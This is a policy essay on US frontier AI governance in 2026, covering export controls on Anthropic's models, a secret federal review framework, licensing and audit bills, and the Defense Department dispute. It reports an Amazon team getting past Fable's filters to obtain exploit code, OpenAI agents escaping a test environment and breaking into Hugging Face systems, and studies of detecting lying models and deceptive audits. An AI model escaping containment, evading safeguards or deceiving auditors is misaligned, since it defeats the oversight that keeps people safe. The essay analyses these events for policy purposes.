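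Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The other, from a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The first is an odd basis for cutting off civilians in countries such as Canada. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner.

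It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets text back, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown found those opinions still posted on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if BIS already had that power.

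One possible reply for the government comes from Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain what someone needs to develop a cyberweapon. That is plausible, but it supports blocking only those answers. It would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them.

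The other reply is that foreigners could copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, as Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing. But BIS has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Harvard Law Review adds that the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from them.

The ban shut out American citizens because Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address may indicate a country, but neither establishes nationality. By those measures, a German student in Boston looks much like her American classmates. Many requests also reach Claude through other companies' software, so Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers' employees too. It could perhaps have built passport checks eventually,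 but the order took effect immediately, and a wrong guess about a user's nationality could have been a crime.

### The Amazon report

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic later confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's filters. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

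The administration's case comes largely from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks says that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass that could make a cyberweapon work. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By this account, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort.

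Anthropic described the same bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In its tests, many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit. If these results are right, taking Fable offline protected nobody from this technique, because an attacker could use another model.

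Anthropic had a commercial interest in the results, so its tests are not neutral evidence. But they are specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them, whereas the administration has not publicly made as detailed a case. On the other hand, Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little reason to invent a problem. Officials also could not have known on 12 June whether someone would extend a narrow bypass into a broad one.

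Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers did not share the concern behind the order, at least by the end of June.

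The bypass also cannot explain the ban on Mythos 5, which had no hacking filters to get past. Officials may have worried about foreign staff at the partner organisations, or about theft, but Lutnick mentioned neither in his letter. When he eased the controls, he allowed the unfiltered model back first, which makes sense if the main concern was how many people could use it.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. It received no formal notice, and it complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had presented its evidence only verbally. But according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic therefore probably knew that officials were unhappy, but not that they were about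 to use export law. It isn't publicly clear how long Anthropic had to respond to the Amazon report before the letter arrived.

Anthropic may also have encouraged the government to see its models as weapons. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), mocked the company for describing its product "as a munition in every press release". The criticism has some merit, because a company that tells the public its model is too dangerous to release should expect officials to take an interest in its filters. But the warning was about the unfiltered model, and Anthropic had built Fable's filters in response to it.

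### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments.

Anthropic will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with staff to help them. It will quickly tell officials about serious bypasses of the safeguards and share the fixes for testing. It will also send officials its threat reports before publication, so the US government will see any future report like the one on Malaysia before Malaysians can. Anthropic will also set aside computing power for government research and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

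Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and on the late-June filter, which blocks Amazon's technique. These are mostly sensible steps for a developer, and the early testing may well prevent another dispute of this kind.

The agreement was hardly voluntary, though. Bove points out that Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, and investors would not like a company whose best products the government could switch off. Lutnick maintained that threat on 26 June by reserving the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

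### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners because the government had requested it, though no order required it. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users.

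CAISI then ran more tests, and the government cleared the model on 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. OpenAI launched it two days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in an interview covered in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

OpenAI probably gave in partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. But Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

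The review framework was meant to replace these improvised arrangements. Officials finished it by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August the White House presented it to those three companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would learn the details (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

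Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from leaks. Sources told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment and log in detail who has access to it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so it may be hard to establish afterwards who decided what, and the access log would not show why an official held a model back.

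The framework excludes open-weight models. This is realistic for models that are already public, but before release an open-weight model needs a review more than a closed one does, because it can't be fixed afterward. Developers of open models also still have reason to worry. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they were largely left guessing about rules that their competitors had read, and a coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the rules to be published.

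The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*. By early December, there was no public sign that it had stopped being secret.

### Licensing without a law

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. He accepts that no single step created this system, but says the administration decided which standards models must meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them, all without explicit authorisation from Congress.

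Conner worries most about partisan use. The administration could secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee the same status. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through, perhaps one the president's family had invested in. Or it could demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release, which would be harder to detect than the February edit to Grok's prompt because neither the administration nor the company would want to reveal it.

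No one has shown that any of these hypothetical abuses happened. Choosing a party committee as a partner would also fit badly with the executive order, which provides for early access in order to strengthen cybersecurity. But the public cannot check whether officials are following that purpose without knowing who the partners are and why the government chose them.

Some critics suspect that the June order was retaliation, because Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department. The evidence is mixed. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking skills, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. But two weeks later the administration also restricted OpenAI, which would be unexpected if it were singling out Anthropic. The administration may have treated the companies differently simply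 because OpenAI agreed to wait and Anthropic did not.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, calls the system a de facto involuntary licensing regime in which nobody knows how to get a licence. In his view, the administration itself does not know what safeguards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. This criticism would hold even if every official had acted in good faith. The way the two disputes ended supports him, because a third developer could not work out from either case what it would have to do. Anthropic got its models back after adding a filter and promising to cooperate, and OpenAI got clearance after tests and talks with two cabinet secretaries.

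Kahn reported that Ball also pointed to an inconsistency. The administration was willing to let American companies sell advanced AI chips to China, but its order stopped people in Britain from using a chatbot.

There is still a good case for a government that can act fast. A working bypass can spread online in hours, while a new regulation usually takes months of consultation. The export lawyer Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of product with civilian and military uses that they exist to govern. More generally, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) that governments should now build up their capacity to act because the risks of advanced AI are uncertain.

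Few of the critics dispute this. Conner thinks Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. The disagreement is over what conditions should come with the power. On 12 June, officials had a worrying report from a credible source, and the developer had reportedly refused to pause. A ban of a few days would have been defensible on that evidence, even if the evidence later turned out to be weak. But the need for speed explains much less well why there were still no written reasons on the eighteenth day.

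### Criteria, reasons, appeal and a time limit

Such a power would be easier to check if the government had to publish its criteria in advance, give the developer reasons for a decision, allow an appeal to someone who didn't make it, and say when the restriction will end.

| Requirement | June order | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | None | None, and the hacking test is classified |
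| Reasons | Verbal, and not in the letter | Further testing | Not publicly known |
| Appeal | A licence application or a lawsuit | None known, but OpenAI had agreed to the limits | Not publicly known, but taking part is voluntary |
| Time limit | None, lifted after 18 days | None, lasted 13 days | Up to 30 days |

Some secrecy about the criteria is reasonable, because if the government published its test questions, developers could train their models to do well on them and attackers might learn which abilities to look for. But the government could still publish the kinds of ability that concern it, how well safeguards must hold up and whether it compares a model with others already on the market. That comparison could have settled much of the argument over Fable. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether other available models had the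 same capability and whether it had tested them all against one standard (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would measure how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. The scale looks useful, but a government that adopted it should remember that the companies drafting it would be subject to it.

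Reasons can be useful without being public. The department could have given Anthropic a written explanation with the classified parts removed, and shown the rest to members of Congress, who had offered to attend a classified briefing. The explanation would also have shown whether officials were worried about Amazon's technique, foreign spies or something else.

The formal way out of the June order was to apply for a licence from the department that had imposed it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter doesn't require their formal approval. One cabinet secretary could therefore restrict a model without them, while a developer that wanted an exception might need all three to agree. For any restriction that lasts longer than a few days, it would make more sense to require the three departments' agreement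 to impose it and let one secretary grant exceptions.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to have the order cancelled, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided whether using a model is an export. Anthropic was better placed to bring a case, but it needed the government's goodwill for its next release. Other developers will face the same pressure, so courts may continue to leave short restrictions unreviewed.

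An automatic expiry date would be the simplest improvement. An emergency order could lapse after two weeks, for example, unless the department gave written reasons and a judge agreed to extend it. The August framework has a 30-day limit, but BIS could still send a developer an "is informed" letter on day 31. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

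## Proposals to license AI developers, operators and auditors

In June 2026 the US government came close to licensing frontier models without a law setting out how to do so. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed such laws since 2023, and their bills have moved from licensing the companies that build AI towards licensing the auditors who check those companies.

According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, a licence gives its holder a privilege, including some protection from competitors, and imposes duties on how the holder behaves. Brookings considers the duties far more important and would apply them to everyone who offers AI, with or without a licence.

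### Five things a licence could cover

Lawfare identifies three stages at which lawmakers could require a licence: setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it. They could also license the people who use the finished model or check the developer's work. The table sets out a plausible version of five licences, with hardware setup included in the training stage.

| Licence to | What the applicant would have to show | Who would decide | What would lose the licence |
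|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Protection against theft, a testing plan, a way to stop training | A national AI regulator | Secret training, ignored warning signs |
| Release a model | Test results for dangerous abilities, safeguards that hold up | A national AI regulator | Hidden results, serious flaws left unrepaired |
| Operate AI in a sensitive setting | Staff who can supervise the system and take over from it | The sector's own regulator | A failed drill, a concealed accident |
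| Use a dangerous capability | Identity, a legitimate need, secure logins | The developer today, or a public body | Resold access, attacks without the target's consent |
| Audit developers | Independence, skill, sound methods | A government department | A conflict of interest, a misleading report |

A training licence would apply earliest, and it would cover models that a company keeps for its own use. But because the model would not exist yet, the regulator could examine little besides the company's security and plans. ControlAI, a campaign group, also proposes licensing large-scale computing power, on condition that licensees track their hardware and check who their customers are.

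A release licence rests on better evidence because testers can examine the finished model. It works badly for open-weight models because a regulator that withdraws the licence cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. When deciding whether to grant the licence, the regulator would have to assume that users will remove every safeguard they can.

Anthropic and OpenAI already run a private form of licensing for a dangerous capability. They vet people who want models with fewer filters on hacking requests, and applicants they reject cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. A public licence could give applicants that right, but it would also let the government choose who may do security research.

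Lawmakers disagree about whether to focus regulation on AI models or on their uses. Rules on models put most of the paperwork on developers, while rules on uses leave developers freer to experiment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds serious objections to both approaches and points out that rules on uses can be just as onerous.

### What a reactor operator has to prove

The United States licenses each nuclear power plant and, separately, each person who works its controls. To get an operator's licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a candidate must pass a medical check, a written exam and a practical test, part of it on a simulator that behaves like the plant. The licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years. The holder takes a practical test every year and a written one at least every two years, and must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the licence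 active. The commission can revoke the licence if the operator breaks its conditions or lied in the application.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a licence for a shift supervisor at a water plant to oversee a particular AI agent controlling particular pumps. An examiner could feed the agent a false pressure reading in a simulator, then time how long the supervisor takes to notice, switch the agent off and take manual control of the pumps.

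The comparison fails when the developer updates the model. A reactor changes slowly, and its owner has to keep the simulator matched to it, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon. The supervisor will then have been tested on a system that the plant no longer uses. The licence would have to name the model version and require a new test after any significant change. These requirements would be a burden, but they would also give utilities a reason to refuse updates they don't need.

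### From licensing developers to testing them

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework for AI legislation in September 2023. They proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The framework never became law.

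Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, replaced the licence with compulsory testing by the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and parameters on request. Those that released a model without taking part, even as open source, would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day.

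The bill required developers to take part before releasing a model but set no standard that the model had to meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could still have released its model after receiving an alarming report. But the department would have had to propose permanent rules within 360 days, including options for licensing and "potential nationalization".

Thresholds based on computing power are easy to check, but they become outdated as less computing is needed to reach the same level of ability. If the amount needed fell by two thirds every year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations this year would take 10^26 next year and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after. It would drop below the threshold without becoming any less capable. The 2025 bill let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but only Congress could approve it.

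In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a broad bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" every six months to check their precautions. Zweifel-Keegan stresses in *A view from DC* that the draft would not license models, because no agency could veto a release. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

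The rules on frontier models then became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### Who needs a licence under the FRONTIER Act

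Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers only have to register. The duty applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They must pay a fee and file a statement with the Commerce Department that names their owners, offices and contacts. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement. This resembles a licence, but the bill sets no test for developers to pass and no grounds for rejecting a complete and truthful statement. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, which is small for a company of that size.

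The bill requires auditors to have a licence. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods can establish whether a developer keeps risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves plenty of room for judgment. An under secretary of commerce decides on applications, with advice from expert panels.

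An auditor loses its licence if its plan was misleading, it stops following the plan, it loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. It also loses the licence if a model it verified turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer did not follow its advice.

Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed auditor. Those that meet only the lower thresholds need an ordinary outside audit once a year. The licensed auditor reports at least every six months to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold a bad report from the department. The auditor may only recommend changes, however, so the developer can ignore a bad report for a while. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce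 secretary within 72 hours.

An administration that disliked the scheme could stall it by not licensing any auditors. The duty to hire a licensed auditor begins only a year after the under secretary licenses the first one that has room for a client.

The bill also makes it harder than the 2025 bill did to keep the computing threshold up to date. The under secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it, even though it is meant to capture every model that poses a catastrophic risk. Capturing them all will probably require a lower threshold as training becomes more efficient.

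The bill would not cover most of the misuse in the earlier cases. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or property with more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Neither profiling Malaysian voters nor telling Grok to ignore criticism of its owner qualifies. The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

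### Emergency orders and a kill switch

The FRONTIER Act would still let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to stop the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and send a copy to Congress within three days. The penalty for violating an order could be $10 million a day.

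This would correct several faults of the order against Anthropic, which gave no written reasons and had no end date. But the developer's first appeal would go to the secretary who issued the order. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's models were restricted for 18 days, so a judge would probably not have reviewed that order under this bill either.

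The bill would make these orders the only lawful way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter relied on different grounds, foreign military intelligence and emerging technology. A future secretary could cite the same grounds and argue that the limits do not apply.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order developers to use that ability after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).

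That gives a named official the authority to order a stop, but only for a limited set of events. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. Read literally, this could cover a customer using the model to attack a water plant, since the developer did not intend the attack. It would not cover a developer that deliberately used its model to do harm.

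Open-weight models are harder for both bills to address, because an emergency order can bind the developer and anyone who knowingly works with the developer, but it can't switch off copies on other people's computers. A kill-switch requirement with no exception would in effect ban developers from publishing the weights of any model it covered. Congress should debate such a ban openly instead of creating one by accident.

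### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants the government to have more power than the FRONTIER Act would give it. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let the government block or delay dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. In the example above, the lower computing threshold would keep models of a given ability under the rules for about two years longer.

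*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) added a government power to block risky training to Amodei's plan. A company could start training unless the government objected, whereas a licence would require approval first. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

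The plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), which means that an industry has bent the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests.

The suspicion is reasonable. Sam Altman proposed licences for powerful models to a Senate committee in May 2023, when OpenAI was the market leader. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more sales than a small one. Whoever writes the first draft of a technical rule often has the most influence over it, and the three leading developers have all published blueprints for federal legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*.

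But a law with high thresholds does not fit the usual account of big firms shutting out start-ups. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new company could raise and spend several billion dollars before it needed a licensed auditor. The waiting period Amodei proposes would also burden the leading company most, because a company that is behind does not have a much stronger model to hold back.

Capture is more likely to come through the people who do the checking. Auditors will want to be hired again, and officials may hope to work for the companies later. Developers of open-weight models could also lose out if regulators assume that every developer can monitor its users. These are better reasons to publish the rules and limit movement between the industry and its auditors than to have no rules, because informal control can also favour large companies. The administration that Sacks advises showed its secret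 review framework to the biggest developers, while smaller ones had to guess what was in it.

### What auditors would need to see

Licensing auditors achieves little if developers can choose what the auditors see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four assurance levels, which indicate how much outsiders can rely on an audit.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system, with limited internal information, and trusts most of the company's statements. This can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests detect, but not intentional concealment. An AAL-2 audit takes months at least. The auditor interviews staff, reads records of decisions, repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one the public uses. This can reveal negligence and cherry-picked results, but probably not sophisticated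 fraud.

At AAL-3, auditors stay for years and may examine any system or decision, which exposes most concealment. At AAL-4, surprise inspections and hardware checks are meant to catch even a well-resourced company that is actively trying to deceive auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 within months. They thought the two higher levels might be ready during 2027 with enough investment.

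The FRONTIER Act seems to aim for something like AAL-2. Its auditors could demand unredacted records, interviews and access to systems, and would have to report any material limit on their access. An AAL-1 audit of Grok in April 2025 would have missed the unauthorised edit to its prompt the following month. Even continuous monitoring might have caught the edit only after users noticed it.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much different kinds of access help auditors. In one experiment, a simulated developer cheated by giving the auditor the model's answer to a different question, and the auditor had to detect the swap. The score was the probability that the auditor's detector would rate a random cheating answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. With only the final answers, the detector scored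 about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. Access to the model's internal calculations raised the average to roughly 0.7. The audited models were small and artificial, but the same problem should arise with larger ones, because a cheating developer can choose an answer that looks plausible.

In another task, detecting lies by four large language models, more data could partly make up for a lack of access to the model's internals. With 3,000 conversations and no internal access, the detector scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 on only 100 conversations and 0.98 on 3,000. But on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access. A regulator should therefore not accept a clean result from a lie detector as proof that a model is honest.

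Asking more questions and using more computing power helped more than access to the model's internals in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. A single access rule for all audits would either expose trade secrets for no benefit or give some auditors far too little access. The Commerce Department could set minimum access for each kind of audit when it writes its rules.

Real investigations have had much less access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

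Another weakness is who pays the auditors. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire their own auditors, who must show that they are independent of the industry that presumably pays them. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source at AAL-3, and propose an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation. The bill gives that oversight role to the Commerce Department. It also protects licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work without some protection, but this leaves the loss of a licence as the main deterrent to poor auditing. The department may hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three auditors exist.

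Government auditors would avoid some of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private market. The framework it discusses would require tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the framework would depend heavily on CAISI having enough staff.

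### What the states already require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these laws licenses developers or auditors. The table below compares them with the two federal texts, using details from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and the FRONTIER Act.

| | Usual deadline to report an incident | Highest penalty | Outside audit | Ownership filing |
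|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | No | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | Yes, auditor needs no licence | Yes |
| June 2026 draft | 15 days | $1 million per violation per day | Yes, by a licensed auditor | No |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Yes, licensed for the largest developers | Yes |

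Reporting deadlines apply only to incidents that the law covers. The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting in California, because SB 53 defines critical incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside a test. OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because it lists loss of control of a model as an incident in its own right.

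In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting rules on developers. The June draft limited its block on state laws to three years, but the FRONTIER Act sets no end date. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue over violations, but state legislatures could not pass stricter rules if the federal ones were weak. A single standard would save developers from following fifty, but an expiry date would make Congress check whether the standard works before extending it.

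No final vote on these bills is expected soon. Any that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will then control both houses, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026).

### Two applicants for an operator's licence

None of these federal bills would require licences for the organisations that run AI systems, although several of the cases depended on what an operator did. If a state began to require such licences, a water utility and a political consultancy might both apply.

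Suppose a water utility wants an AI agent to run its pumps. The state's drinking-water regulator is the natural body to decide whether to allow this, because American states already certify the people who run water plants. The regulator could require a simulator test, a separate pressure gauge, fixed limits on pump speed and a command log outside the agent's control. It could also make staff run the plant by hand for a day. Each requirement has a clear result, and an engineer from another state could repeat the test. The utility would lose its licence if it removed the limits, hid an accident or let its trained staff leave without replacing them.

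The main objection is cost. A town with one part-time operator could not meet all these requirements, so the state might license a regional team to supervise agents at twenty small plants. It could also exempt an agent that only recommends changes, as long as a person actually checks them. The licence would not stop outside attackers, since they would not apply for one, but it would make the plant harder to damage if they got in.

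The consultancy wants to use AI to write and send messages to voters. An examiner could check its passwords and records, but the danger is in what it plans to tell people and in whose name. A dishonest firm would submit harmless samples. If the regulator judged the messages, a government official would decide which political arguments may reach voters, perhaps including arguments against that official's own party.

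American courts would almost certainly reject that. In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a village's rule that people needed a permit before going door to door to promote a cause. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers wait for a licence before they could ask for donations. A consultancy keeps this protection even when it is paid, and probably also when it drafts its messages with software.

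Malaysia shows why the objection matters in practice. Its communications regulator answers to the government. If that regulator had issued the licences, it could have refused one to the opposition's consultants and approved the people who set out to inflate the prime minister's view count.

A narrower rule than licensing would work better. The law could ban specific deceptions, such as invented voters and false polling dates, and require paid political operators to register and name their clients. Registration would have to be automatic, so that no official could refuse it. Courts have generally accepted rules that require disclosure of who pays for election advertising. A foreign operator could ignore the register, but a campaign that hired an unregistered operator would break the law in its own country, where investigators can demand its invoices.

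## Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department over permitted uses

Early in 2026, months before the June export order, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude for two purposes. The department then labelled Anthropic a risk to national security, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it had the right to do so.

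### The contract and the two refused uses

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

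Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its public one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

Without the word "mass", the policy would also rule out surveillance of a single suspect. The D.C. Circuit's majority omitted the word from its opening summary of the dispute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In the same opinion's illustration of autonomous warfare, Claude identifies a target, determines that the conditions for an attack are satisfied and launches the strike. A drone whose operator approves each strike would presumably be allowed. Neither phrase specifies how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass", or how quickly an operator can approve strikes before the human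 check becomes a formality.

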